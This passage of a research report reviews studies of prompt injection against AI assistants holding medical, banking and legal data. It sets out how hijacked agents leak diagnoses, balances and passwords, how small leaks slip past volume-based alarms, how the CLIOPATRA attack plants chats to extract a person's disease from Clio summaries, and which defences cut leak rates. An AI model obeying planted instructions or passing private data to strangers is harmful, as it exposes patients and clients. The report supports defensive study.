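Masking both direct and indirect identifiers reduced the score by 1.86, far more than the 0.57 total from masking each alone. Loiseau and colleagues take this as a sign that the two kinds of information increase the risk when they occur together. The main finding, though, is that either kind alone is enough to keep a document sensitive. Starting from the fully masked text, restoring only the indirect identifiers raises the score to 2.91, and restoring only the direct ones raises it to 3.02. Restoring both raises it only a little further, so a clinic that masks just one kind gains little.

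The scores are only a rough guide. Masking 30% of the words at random raised the average to 3.56, and the test masked all the indirect identifiers together, so it can't isolate the effect of a diagnosis. The main reason to choose the pair is what an attacker can do with it.

### The fifty-bit calculation

The pair is also very small. Information theory measures size in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Each added bit doubles the number of possibilities a message can distinguish, so picking one item out of *N* takes log₂ *N* bits, rounded up.

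StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) gives the United Nations projection for July 2026 as 8.30 billion people. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world population at 8.2 billion, which leads to the same answer. The United States uses a list of codes called ICD-10-CM for diagnoses. HCC Buddy's *FY2027 ICD-10-CM* (2026) counts 74,879 billable codes in the version in force since 1 October.

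- One person: log₂ 8,300,000,000 ≈ 32.95, so 33 bits.
- One diagnosis: log₂ 74,879 ≈ 16.19, so 17 bits.
- Both together: 33 + 17 = 50 bits, or a little over six bytes.

EFF, the digital rights group, did the first of these sums for the population of 2007 and also arrived at 33.

Fifty bits is a theoretical minimum because it assumes that the sender and receiver share a numbered list of everyone alive, which doesn't exist. Hayes (2014), in *Uniquely Me!*, reports a related objection from Barth-Jones of Columbia University, that nobody can prove a combination of attributes is unique without a complete register of the population. Identification is therefore a matter of probability. But the attacker rarely has to consider everyone in the world. If the letter went to a clinic with 10,000 patients, 14 bits are enough to pick out one of them, and the total falls to 31.

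In practice a model would just write the words. "Maria Lindqvist: HIV positive" is 29 characters. A full patient record might have 30,000 characters, or about ten pages, so the line that matters is about a thousandth of the record.

An alarm that goes off when an assistant sends out an unusual amount of data could catch the full record, but it would miss the line containing the diagnosis. If the clinic lowered the threshold enough to catch that line, the alarm would go off all day, because even a doctor's search for "does warfarin interact with clarithromycin" sends 42 characters to an outside site. *Silent Egress* (2026) similarly notes that data can get past limits on individual requests if it is sent in small enough amounts.

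Even a bulk theft could involve little data. A name and a diagnosis for each of the clinic's 10,000 patients would come to about 300,000 characters, less than a typical phone photo. But the assistant would have to open 10,000 records to compile the list, and those entries in the access log would be far more noticeable than the transfer. The access log doesn't help detect the theft of a single patient's data, because the doctor had asked the assistant to work on that record.

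### How well can models rank sensitivity?

When an injected prompt lets the model choose what to send, the quality of the choice depends on the model's judgement. The best evidence on that judgement comes from comparing models with people, who don't agree much among themselves. Meisenbacher and colleagues had about 55 people rate each of 250 texts, including blog posts, emails, reviews and medical questions. Agreement among the raters was 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

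The larger models' ratings were much closer to the average human rating than to any one person's. Agreement among the seven closed models was high, at 0.84, while agreement between the two smallest open models was only 0.13. Meisenbacher and colleagues conclude that models tend to overrate sensitivity, but the small models are mostly responsible for this. The average human rating was 2.4, and five of the seven closed models gave lower ratings on average. All of these models are now outdated.

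Loiseau and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer open model, Mistral Large 3, which scored 0.716 against the average human rating. They then used its ratings of about 200,000 texts to train the small model that scored the court documents. The small model has only 150 million parameters but scored slightly higher than Mistral Large 3, at 0.737. A small model can therefore judge sensitivity roughly as the average person would. Defenders can use such a model too, because it can run on a clinic's own computers and check text before it leaves.

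Judging whether a particular person should receive information is harder for a model than judging how sensitive it is. In *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the sensitivity of different kinds of information much as people did, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.92. When the question included who was sharing the information and why, the correlations fell to 0.47 and 0.49 in one test and about 0.75 in another. Both models are now outdated, but the results show that these are separate tasks. The attacker only needs the model to pick out the sensitive item, while protecting the patient also requires it to recognize that a stranger shouldn't have it.

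Newer benchmarks mostly test the harder task. *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (2026) checks whether a model respects rules about who may see an employee's data. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) comes nearer to ranking, because it weights each private item by severity. It divides the total weight of the items a model wrongly disclosed by the total weight of the items the model should have withheld. If a model should withhold a diagnosis with a weight of 5 and an appointment time with a weight of 1, and it leaks only the diagnosis, it has leaked half of the items but 83% of the weight. The benchmark's designers set the weights, so the result doesn't show how the model would have ranked the two items.

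*Ransomware 3.0* (2025), a study of malware directed by a language model, comes closest to testing an attacker's actual request. The researchers planted ten sensitive files on each of several kinds of machine and counted how many the models identified. On controllers, the computers that run equipment, the models found 63% to 69% of the files on average. They did better on personal computers and company servers, where the files held personal information that would obviously cause harm if made public. The controller files were harder because a model might have to open them and reason about what they meant. Much professional data is probably hard to recognize for the same reason. For example, blood results can be the most sensitive item in a record without containing any alarming words.

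None of these studies gave a hijacked assistant a full patient record, told it to send the most sensitive fact, and compared its choice with a doctor's. Ravia published the EchoLeak instruction without any measure of how good Copilot's choices were. The most sensitive fact may also not be the most valuable to a thief, who might prefer an account number to an intimate confession. But an attacker doesn't need a perfect ranking, because many records contain several facts that would hurt the patient, and leaking the second or third most sensitive could do nearly as much damage as leaking the first.

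## Which data does a hijacked model hand over, and which does it withhold?

A model that obeys an injected request may still leave out part of what the attacker asked for. If the paragraph in the clinic's letter had asked for a password as well as the diagnosis, the assistant might have sent only the diagnosis. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, using a simulated banking agent. They planted four different requests for a customer's data and recorded what six models gave away.

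### How AgentDojo works

The simulated bank is part of *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the test suite that Edelman and colleagues also used. Its four settings are an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has tools and a store of invented data that the tools can read and change. Some of the data contains gaps where a tester can insert an injection, such as in an email in the user's inbox.

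Within each setting, the suite pairs every legitimate task with every attacker's goal. The bank has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 pairs, and the four settings together have 629. After each run, ordinary code checks the data and the tool calls to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

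AgentDojo measures attack success rate, the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. It also measures utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack. Researchers still use the suite, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models on it.

The original results suggested that the type of data matters. GPT-4o carried out 48% of the attackers' goals overall, but attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was openly security-sensitive, such as emailing someone an authentication code. Alizadeh and colleagues thought AgentDojo's own leak tasks were too narrow because the data to be stolen came from outside sources the attacker controlled, so they tested whether an agent would leak any data it had seen while working on its task.

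### Four requests for a customer's data

The researchers planned to use a single request, but in early trials the models behaved noticeably more cautiously when it contained the word "password". They therefore wrote four versions of the request, each with an instruction to email the data to an outside address. They ran every version against the bank's 16 tasks, for 64 runs per model. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, and Meta's open models Llama-3 (70B) and Llama-4 (17B). All six are now outdated, so the differences between types of data are more useful than the overall rates.

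| The request asks for | Runs in which any requested item leaked | Runs in which the password leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Balance and address | Up to 93% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet); 55% on Llama-4 | Not requested |
| Balance and password | More than for the password alone on most models | 18.75% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 12.5% on Llama-4, none on the others |
| Balance, password and address | More than for the password alone on most models | Some on every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo |
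| Password alone | None, except on Llama-4 | None, except on Llama-4 |

The attacks succeeded about 20% of the time on average across the models, with Llama-4 the highest at 40%. Models often complied and refused in the same reply. In one example, the agent gave the customer's balance and city, then apologised for not sharing the password, saying that would be a severe security risk. The agent evidently failed to detect that the request came from a stranger, since it would otherwise have withheld the balance too.

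The study counts an attack as successful if any requested item leaks. This explains much of the apparent benefit of asking for a password together with other data, because an attack that leaks the account balance but not the password still counts as a success. When the researchers counted only leaked passwords, the success rates were much lower.

Alizadeh and colleagues also conclude that a model is more likely to leak the password when the request includes other items. The evidence is weak. They tested each request only 16 times on each model, so a single leak adds 6.25 percentage points to the leak rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the password three times when the request included one other item and never when it included two.

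A follow-up test used a wider range of data and found the same pattern. The researchers classed items such as Social Security numbers, passport numbers and card numbers as highly sensitive, and others such as dates of birth, occupations and account balances as less sensitive. The highly sensitive items leaked more often when the request mixed them with the others, but the models still protected them better than the less sensitive ones. The researchers devised the classification themselves, and it put phone numbers in the same group as passwords, although many people would rather give a stranger their phone number than their bank balance.

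The scoring code published for the follow-up test counts an item as leaked if its value appears in either the agent's output or the log of its tool calls. But the output goes to the customer, so a balance that appears only there hasn't reached the attacker unless the chat window also offers an outbound route, such as an automatically loaded image. The study's rates are therefore better evidence of what a model will disclose than of how often an attacker would receive the data.

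### Tasks that resemble the theft

The 16 tasks cover only part of what a bank's customers ask for, so Alizadeh and colleagues used language models to help write 32 more. The full set of 48 involves more than 30 types of personal data. The researchers ran the original four requests against this set using only GPT-4o, and report an average success rate of about 15%.

This looks like an improvement on 20%, but the earlier figure averages six models. The study's tables for GPT-4o alone show 7.8% on the original 16 tasks and 11.4% on all 48, so the larger set actually produced more leaks. (The 11.4% doesn't quite match the 15% in the text, which the paper leaves unexplained.)

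Attacks succeeded most often when the customer wanted to look up account information or manage a profile and login settings, and less often when the customer wanted to transfer money or analyse past spending. The researchers attribute the difference to how closely the injected request resembles the customer's. An agent looking up a customer's balance has already fetched private data to report it, so a request to send it to one more address seems part of the same job. The same request is more out of place in the middle of a payment.

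Scoring may account for some of the difference. If the researchers used the published check here too, an agent that ignored the injection and correctly told a customer their balance could have counted as leaking it. The explanation is still plausible, and it is a concern for the clinic, where the doctor asks the assistant to read and report private data all day.

Knowing the customer's name helped the attacker only slightly. On GPT-4o, an injection that addressed nobody by name succeeded 12.7% of the time. This rose to 15.8% when the injection used the customer's real name, and to 16.8% when it also named the right model. The three-point gain from using the customer's name amounts to about two of the 64 runs. In AgentDojo's original test, the correct name added only 0.3 points, but a wrong name cut success from 45.8% to 23.2%, so an attacker who isn't sure of the name is better off leaving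 it out.

### Simple defences at the bank

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested four defences that come with AgentDojo, again on GPT-4o:

- Delimiters mark the start and end of everything a tool returns, and the model's instructions tell it to obey nothing in between.
- A detector, which is a small classifier, scans what each tool returns and stops the agent if it finds an injection.
- Prompt repetition states the user's request again after every tool call.
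- A tool filter makes the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside material, and removes the rest.

| Defence | Attack success, 16 tasks | Utility without attack, 16 tasks | Attack success, 48 tasks | Utility without attack, 48 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 87.5% | 11.4% | 81.2% |
| Delimiters | 7.0% | 78.8% | 10.3% | 73.1% |
| Detector | 0% | 43.8% | 1.5% | 47.9% |
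| Prompt repetition | 0% | 25.0% | 7.3% | 79.1% |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 50.0% | 1.0% | 83.3% |

The detector and prompt repetition both stopped every attack on the 16 tasks, but neither did so on the 48. With prompt repetition, the agent completed only a quarter of its legitimate tasks in the smaller set, so it may have failed to carry out the attacks because it was failing at most tasks. On the larger set, it completed 79% of its tasks and leaked data in 7.3% of runs.

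The tool filter performed best on the larger set, with almost no leaks and no loss of utility. If a customer only wants to know a balance, the agent doesn't need to send email, so the filter removes the email tool and the agent can't carry out the injected request. In the clinic, a filter could have removed web browsing while the assistant summarised the letter, but not if the doctor had also asked for a check against the drug guidelines. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17% of their test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack.

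None of these attacks was adaptive, and Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that prompt repetition would survive one that was.

### Does the model respond to the label or to the harm?

In the banking results, the models gave out home addresses but withheld passwords, which suggests that they refuse based more on what the data is called than on the harm its loss would do. A customer can change a stolen password in a minute. A home address is much harder to change, and its disclosure could be far more dangerous for someone hiding from a violent former partner.

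The results don't prove this. People often have good reasons to send an address by email, but almost never a password, so a model that had learned only what people normally send would behave in much the same way. A better test keeps the secret the same and changes how the request describes it. Rahman and Kim (2026) ran this test on GPT-4o in *The Framing Gap* and found that words associated with credentials in the injected text made the model more cautious, while its standing instruction to keep the secret confidential made little difference.

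An attacker may get around a model's refusal to share a specific piece of data by asking for the document that contains it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that managed a mailbox in which researchers had planted personal details. The agent refused when a stranger asked for the Social Security number in an email, but when the stranger asked for the whole email, it sent everything, including the number, a bank account and medical details. This is a single case, and the stranger asked openly in a chat, so it doesn't show how often a hidden instruction would succeed.

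### Newer models

Two 2026 studies of newer models break down leaks by type of data. They measured how much private data agents pass on during ordinary work, with no planted instruction to steal it. The results are evidence about what models treat as private, but not about how models respond to an attacker.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 agents 936 office tasks, such as sending a hiring manager an update on a job candidate. The files the agents needed also contained details that the recipient shouldn't see. On average, the agents leaked 84.7% of personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details, but only 29.4% of Social Security numbers and 17.1% of credit card details. The researchers kept only tasks that had already made a trial agent leak, so the overall rates are high by design.

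The simulated bank showed broadly the same pattern. It extends to health data, since the agents broke rules on medical confidentiality less often than general privacy rules. A model may therefore give some protection to a diagnosis such as HIV, which it recognises as sensitive, and less to the blood results that imply it. Relevance could also explain part of the pattern, because a candidate's preferences seem more relevant to a hiring update than a card number does.

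The other study, *VisualLeakBench* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), fits less well. It showed four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, screenshots containing invented personal data and asked them either to save useful details in a note or to email those details to an operations inbox. The models copied API keys, which are passwords for software, in 36.4% of runs, ordinary passwords in 71.4% and email addresses in 97.4%. This matches the bank results, but the models also copied 92.5% of PINs and 91.5% of Social Security numbers, both of which have obvious labels.

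The studies' results may differ because of the task. The screenshot models had to preserve what they saw, and an operations inbox doesn't look like an outside recipient. When the researchers gave the same models a search engine instead, personal data appeared in only 1% of the queries. An instruction not to transcribe personal data cut copying into notes and emails from 78.8% to 2.0%, mostly because the models stopped using the tools. Email addresses were the only type of personal data still copied, in 20% of runs.

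Newer models don't reliably protect passwords either. In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to sign in to a user's accounts through links that led to fake login pages. Every model gave account details to a fake page in some runs, and every model also did so in a second test, where the user had asked it only to sort an inbox. This is phishing, not prompt injection, because the page only imitates a service. Real login pages also ask for passwords, so the agent has to check the address to know that anything is wrong.

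## What is at risk in medical settings?

The attacker used the paragraph planted in the clinic's letter to request the patient's name and most sensitive diagnosis. The assistant also holds several other kinds of data that could harm the patient if leaked, some of which it produces itself.

| What the assistant holds or produces | What someone could do with it once it has a name attached |
|---|---|
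| Identifiers, such as date of birth, address and insurance number | Obtain treatment or drugs as the patient, which can also leave a stranger's illness in the patient's record |
| Diagnoses | Blackmail the patient, or tell an employer or partner |
| Test results | Work out a diagnosis, sometimes before the patient has heard it (genetic results also expose relatives) |
| Psychiatric history | Discredit the patient at work or in a custody dispute |
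| Reproductive history | Report an abortion where it is illegal, or tell a violent partner |
| Draft assessments that no clinician has confirmed | Spread a suspicion that may be false and that the patient has had no chance to dispute |
| Billing codes | Look up the diagnosis or treatment each code stands for |

The billing codes that made up 17 of the 50 bits in the earlier calculation are shorthand for diagnoses. B20, for example, means HIV disease. These codes are easy to overlook because they look like paperwork.

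If a thief steals a card number, the bank cancels it, issues another and usually refunds the loss, but nobody can give a patient a new medical history. In 2020, patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, received emails demanding money to keep their stolen therapy notes private, though paying could not guarantee that the thief had deleted every copy.

In October 2026, Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients that a worker had uploaded their data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI*). The incident did not involve prompt injection. The patients were offered credit monitoring, the usual compensation, which can reveal a loan taken out in someone's name but does nothing about a disclosed diagnosis.

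Rare diseases and unusual treatment histories make patients easier to re-identify even without their names, as *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* points out.

### Where untrusted text enters

An attacker who hides instructions in a referral letter can choose the victim, because the clinic will open the letter alongside the record of the patient it names. A message sent through a patient's account also targets that patient's record. Patients have little reason to steal their own records, so the main dangers with these messages are a hijacked account and an assistant that can search other patients' records while it drafts a reply.

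Uploaded scans and photographs can also contain instructions. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* cites Clusmann and colleagues, who showed that instructions embedded in images could make models significantly worse at detecting malignant lesions. A clinic that screens only the text of incoming documents would miss such instructions.

Assistants may also retrieve treatment guidelines and journal articles. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) is a medical benchmark in which some of the retrieved documents contain planted instructions, for example in a false guideline update. The attacker can't choose the patient, since the assistant might retrieve the document while working on anyone's case, but one document could reach many clinics.

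Attackers can also plant instructions in the descriptions of outside tools. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked agents in 14 simulated fields of work, including medicine. Across all 14, instructions in tool descriptions succeeded against a Gemini 3 Pro agent 63.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for instructions in the data it read. The researchers suggest that agents treat such data as more external than their own tools. If so, a clinic should check a new tool's description at least as carefully as its incoming mail.

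### Many studies measure bad advice

Most research on prompt injection in medicine tests whether an attacker can make a model give dangerous advice, rather than whether the model leaks data. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, researchers altered patients' messages to three small commercial models. The models made an unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations. The researchers also tried to get larger models to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in all five attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four of five.

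These conversations contained no patient records to steal, and the study counted only unsafe recommendations. MPIB likewise scores the clinical harm in a model's answer.

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested privacy and elicited leaks in 86% of scenarios. However, the pressure to leak came from the user, so the result is limited evidence of what an assistant would do when an honest doctor asks it to read a letter containing injected instructions.

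### The medical results of the DecodingTrust-Agent Platform

Chen and colleagues had agents diagnose patients, plan treatment and prepare bills. The attacker had eight possible goals, such as getting the agent to order a needlessly expensive test or ignore an allergy. Only one goal, labeled "unnecessary PII" (personally identifiable information), concerned privacy.

The study tested indirect injection, which is planted in tools or other material the agent reads for an honest user, and direct injection, where the user is the attacker and can rewrite the whole request. An automated attacker developed the injections against an agent running on GPT-5.1, with up to ten rounds of revision. The researchers then ran the successful attacks unchanged on other agents, so the results measure how well the attacks transfer. An attacker who adapted them to each agent might do better.

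| Agent | Privacy goal, indirect | Privacy goal, direct | All eight goals, indirect | All eight goals, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI Agents SDK) | 0% | 0% | 37.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI Agents SDK) | 0% | 13.3% | 47.2% | 71.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI Agents SDK) | 40.0% | 20.0% | 62.1% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Claude Code) | 0% | 0% | 16.6% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Claude Code) | 56.7% | 93.3% | 51.7% | 75.1% |
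| Gemini 3 Pro (Google ADK) | 16.7% | 23.3% | 49.1% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (OpenClaw) | 10.0% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenClaw) | 10.0% | 0% | 48.2% | 43.1% |

The names in brackets are the software that runs the model as an agent. Across all eight goals, direct injection worked better than indirect injection on six of the eight agents. Chen and colleagues infer that the user's own instructions influence an agent more strongly than text it finds elsewhere. But in the privacy results, direct injection did better on three agents, worse on three, and equally well on two. The overall finding therefore doesn't give a clinic reason to worry less about data theft through instructions in a letter than about theft by its own staff.

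Most of the agents resisted the privacy goal better than the other goals. None of the eight carried it out when the researchers plainly requested it, with no attack added. Plain requests did get agents to prescribe a drug to which the patient was allergic in 23% to 67% of cases. Chen and colleagues think this is because safety training particularly emphasises privacy. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never complied with the plain privacy request, complied with 93.3% of the optimised ones, so refusal in a simple test is weak evidence of safety.

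The privacy figures appear to come from only about 30 tasks per agent. The policy behind the goal also covers unnecessary collection and access, so an attack can count as successful even if no data reached an outsider.

Newer models may be less vulnerable. GPT-5.5, running in OpenClaw, had overall attack success rates in medical settings of 19.1% for indirect injection and 30.4% for direct injection, well below those of GPT-5.2 in the same software. The study doesn't break these figures down by attack goal.

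Even without an attack, the agents completed only 57% to 93.5% of the diagnostic tasks, so some of the draft diagnoses an attacker could steal from such an agent would be wrong.

### A redesigned report generator

In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) tested whether better software could limit the damage, using an application that wrote hospital reports from invented patient records. For some patients, the application also estimated the probability of Covid-19 from a chest X-ray.

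The threat model has three attackers, none of whom can access the model's internals or the application's server:

- A logged-in user alters a request on its way from the browser to the server.
- Someone with access to a staff account or a connected system writes in the free-text fields of a patient's record.
- Someone who can edit the application's library of reference X-rays adds text to an entry there.

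The second attacker is the closest to whoever planted the paragraph in the clinic's letter.

In the original design, one agent had every tool and all the data. It also reused one conversation for all requests, so an injection in one user's request could retrieve another patient's report. Kearns divided the work among several agents and gave each only the data and tools it needed. The new version assembled prompts on the server, kept no conversation history between requests and screened each request for injections. The redesign followed TRiSM (Trust, Risk and Security Management), a framework from the research company Gartner.

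Kearns ran 20 attack scenarios for each attacker on five small models. Injections in the X-ray library succeeded 31% of the time against the original design and 10% against the new one. For injections in free-text fields, success fell from 42% to 25%. Altered requests succeeded 59% of the time against the original design. Kearns didn't retest them because the new design no longer built prompts from anything the user's browser could change.

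In 70 trials per design where the attacker wanted data or hidden instructions, the number of attacks that disclosed patient records fell from seven to none. Three attacks still worked, but they revealed only technical details such as the system prompt. The result is promising but needs a planned test, because Kearns grouped the attacks by goal after seeing the results, and some had more than one goal.

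The redesign did much less to protect the diagnosis. Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded, 32 changed the reported Covid-19 result. In free-text fields, such attacks succeeded 23 times out of 30 before the redesign and 22 times after. Kearns explains that stealing a record required access that the new design had removed, while changing a diagnosis required only the ability to write the report. The same reasoning applies to theft when the report goes to an outsider. An agent that writes letters to other practices must be able to include diagnoses, so an injection could make it reveal a diagnosis that should have been left out.

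Kearns counted a disclosure when the requested data appeared in the model's output, even though an attacker might not be able to read it. Two scenarios included a way to send patient data out, in an image address. The version planted in the X-ray library failed on every model, while the altered-request version worked on three of the five models in the original design.

As security improved, the share of accurate reports also rose, from 72.5% to 86.5%, although each report took longer to produce. Kearns ran each attack only once per model, scored the results alone and didn't test adaptive attacks.

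### CLIOPATRA

People also discuss their health with general chatbots, and the companies that run them study those conversations. Anthropic does this with Clio, a system designed to show how people use Claude without exposing any individual. A small model summarises each chat and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards small groups. A larger model writes a short description of each remaining group, and another model checks the description for private information.

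In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of this system to learn a particular person's disease. Their attacker can't see the target's chat but knows the target's age, gender and at least one symptom, perhaps from a friend, and has a list of diseases the target might have. The attacker also knows which models the system uses and how large a group must be to avoid being discarded. They can open accounts, submit chats and read the published descriptions.

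The attacker submits chats about a person with the target's age, gender and symptom, so that the software groups them with the target's chat. These chats also contain instructions for the model that describes the group. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker submits 49. The software then keeps the group only if another chat joins it, ideally the target's, so the minimum size that was supposed to hide individuals helps to confirm that the target is there.

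The researchers hid 100 invented medical chats, one at a time, among 1,000 real chats from a public collection. The attacker knew one symptom.

| Models running the copy of Clio | Correct disease, simple text search | Correct disease, descriptions read by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 81% |
| Gemma | 37% | 44% |
| Llama | 37% | 42% |
| Claude | 34% | 39% |

A language model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right 22% of the time, so the attack on Claude, the model family for which Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts, did only modestly better than guessing. But the attack's accuracy figures include guesses made when it had found nothing. When the attacker named a disease only if a matching description contained one, the attack on Claude gave 17 answers and all were right, which would matter more to a blackmailer than the average accuracy.

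The attack weakens as the number of chats grows. With 100,000 chats and five known symptoms, it extracted the disease from 2% of the target chats on Claude, again without an error. The main tests left out Clio's final privacy check, but Annamalai and colleagues tested it separately and found that it missed major leaks.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk and described mitigations it was exploring. In August 2026 it began a pilot that gives outside researchers access to the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and published some of the group descriptions. It also reported that outside testers had failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit didn't consider an attacker who can both plant chats and read the results. That criticism is fair, but nobody has shown the attack working on the live system, where it might require planting a very large number of chats.

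Removing every name from the published descriptions wouldn't prevent this kind of theft, because the attacker already knows who the target is and needs only the diagnosis.

All three studies used simulated or test systems. *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* reported in November 2025 that no large health data breach had been publicly attributed to an attack specific to generative AI.

### Duties under US law

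HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, applies to health plans, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. Under the minimum necessary standard in section 164.502(b) of its regulations, these organisations must make reasonable efforts to use, disclose and request only the health information they need for a given purpose.

The standard exempts disclosures to, and requests by, a healthcare provider for treatment. The other practice could therefore put more in its referral letter than the clinic strictly needed. But the exemption doesn't mention an organisation's internal uses of data, and a software supplier isn't a healthcare provider. Based on the rule's wording, a US clinic can't assume that the exemption lets it load every patient's full record into an assistant. Where the standard applies, section 164.514(d) requires a specific justification for using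 an entire record, although a clinic's policies may give that access to the staff who treat the patient.

The standard also covers access that never leads to a disclosure, a problem that *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) examines in medical agents.

If the assistant sends a patient's diagnosis to a stranger, the clinic must presume a breach unless a risk assessment shows a low probability that the information was compromised. One factor in that assessment is whether anyone acquired or viewed the data. This is hard to establish when the only record of the request is on the assistant provider's servers, as with ShadowLeak.

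The clinic must tell the patient without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. A breach counts as discovered once the clinic knows about it or would have known with reasonable diligence. The clinic must also report a breach affecting 500 or more people to the US health department within the same period, and report smaller ones annually.

HIPAA generally doesn't cover what people tell a consumer chatbot. The Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule requires some companies outside HIPAA, including vendors of personal health records, to notify users and the Commission of a breach.

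### Health data under the GDPR

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. One exception covers medical diagnosis and care by professionals bound to secrecy, so a clinic may use a patient's record. The clinic must still follow the data minimisation principle in Article 5, which has no general exemption for treatment.

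The Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted Article 9 to cover information that people can infer. In case C-184/20 (2022), it held that publishing the name of someone's partner could disclose sensitive data, because readers could infer the person's sexual orientation from it. In case C-21/23 (2024), it treated orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even when the medicine didn't need a prescription and was only probably meant for the customer.

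The court held in its 2023 judgment against Meta (case C-252/21) that Article 9 applies whether or not the information revealed is accurate. The clinic assistant's inference about an unrecorded infection would therefore be health data as soon as the assistant wrote it, even if a doctor later ruled the infection out.

Under Article 33, the clinic must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this deadline to 96 hours. Article 34 requires the clinic to tell the patient without undue delay if the risk is high. The risk would almost certainly be high if a stranger had received the patient's name and HIV diagnosis.

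## What is at risk in financial and legal work?

A lender reading a loan application, or a lawyer reading an opponent's evidence, handles documents from people who would gain by knowing what the reader thinks of them, and one leaked line may be enough to reveal it. The clinic's letter, by contrast, passed between two practices that both wanted the patient treated.

### Money, people and markets

| What the data allows | A line that could leak | How long it keeps its value |
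|---|---|---|
| Moving money | A card number or a one-time login code | Minutes for the code, or until the bank cancels the card |
| Profiling a person | "Two months behind on the mortgage, payslip looks altered" | Days for a balance, years for a default or a suspicion of fraud |
| Trading ahead of the market | "Quarterly profit 20% below forecast" | Until the company publishes |

A short leak can carry any of these. A payment card number usually has 16 digits, but software can calculate the last from the others, so a thief needs only 15. Those take 50 bits (log₂ 10¹⁵ ≈ 49.8), the same as the patient and diagnosis in the earlier calculation. Market news can take fewer. Identifying one company out of 4,000 takes 12 bits, and indicating whether its profit will beat or miss forecasts takes one more.

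An assistant can reduce a year of card transactions to one line, for example that the customer gambles away half of each month's salary.

A fraud assessment may be most valuable to the person it describes. US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and the law forbids them from telling the customer, who might otherwise move the money. An assistant that leaked the bank's suspicion to the customer would defeat the purpose of the report.

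Deal terms can be very valuable to traders, but only until the deal is announced. In December 2016 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused three traders of hacking two New York law firms, reading emails about planned mergers, and making almost $3 million by trading on what they learned. The traders had to copy huge numbers of emails to find a few deals. A hijacked AI assistant could search the emails for them and send only the target company's name and the price.

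### What a lawyer's files reveal

A client's name can itself be a secret. If a leak reveals that a finance director has consulted a criminal defence lawyer, people will guess why.

Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, even when a court would otherwise order it. One sentence, such as "we probably broke the contract", can give an opponent most of what they would want from a twenty-page memo of advice.

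A settlement limit is a single number. Suppose a plaintiff would accept $400,000 and the defendant would pay up to $900,000. Both would accept any figure in between, so they negotiate over which one. A defendant who learns the plaintiff's limit can offer $400,000 and refuse to move, so the leak could be worth as much as $500,000 to the defendant.

If a lawyer's assessment of a case leaks, for example that the client's main witness contradicts herself, the other side can use it the same day by withdrawing a settlement offer or calling that witness for questioning. The client can choose a new settlement limit after a leak, but the weakness in the case remains.

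### Documents from the other side

Lenders have to read what applicants send them, and accounts departments have to open invoices. In US litigation, each side must hand over relevant documents when the other asks, sometimes many thousands, and the recipient's lawyers have to read them to do their job. None of these readers can stop reading outside text, which would be hard but possible for the clinic.

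People who write these documents also often know a good deal about who will read them. An opponent in a lawsuit already wants the settlement limit, so they can ask for it directly instead of asking for the most sensitive item in the file. The SalesBleed test on Salesforce used a sales form to show that an outsider can place text in a company's records through the channel meant for outsiders.

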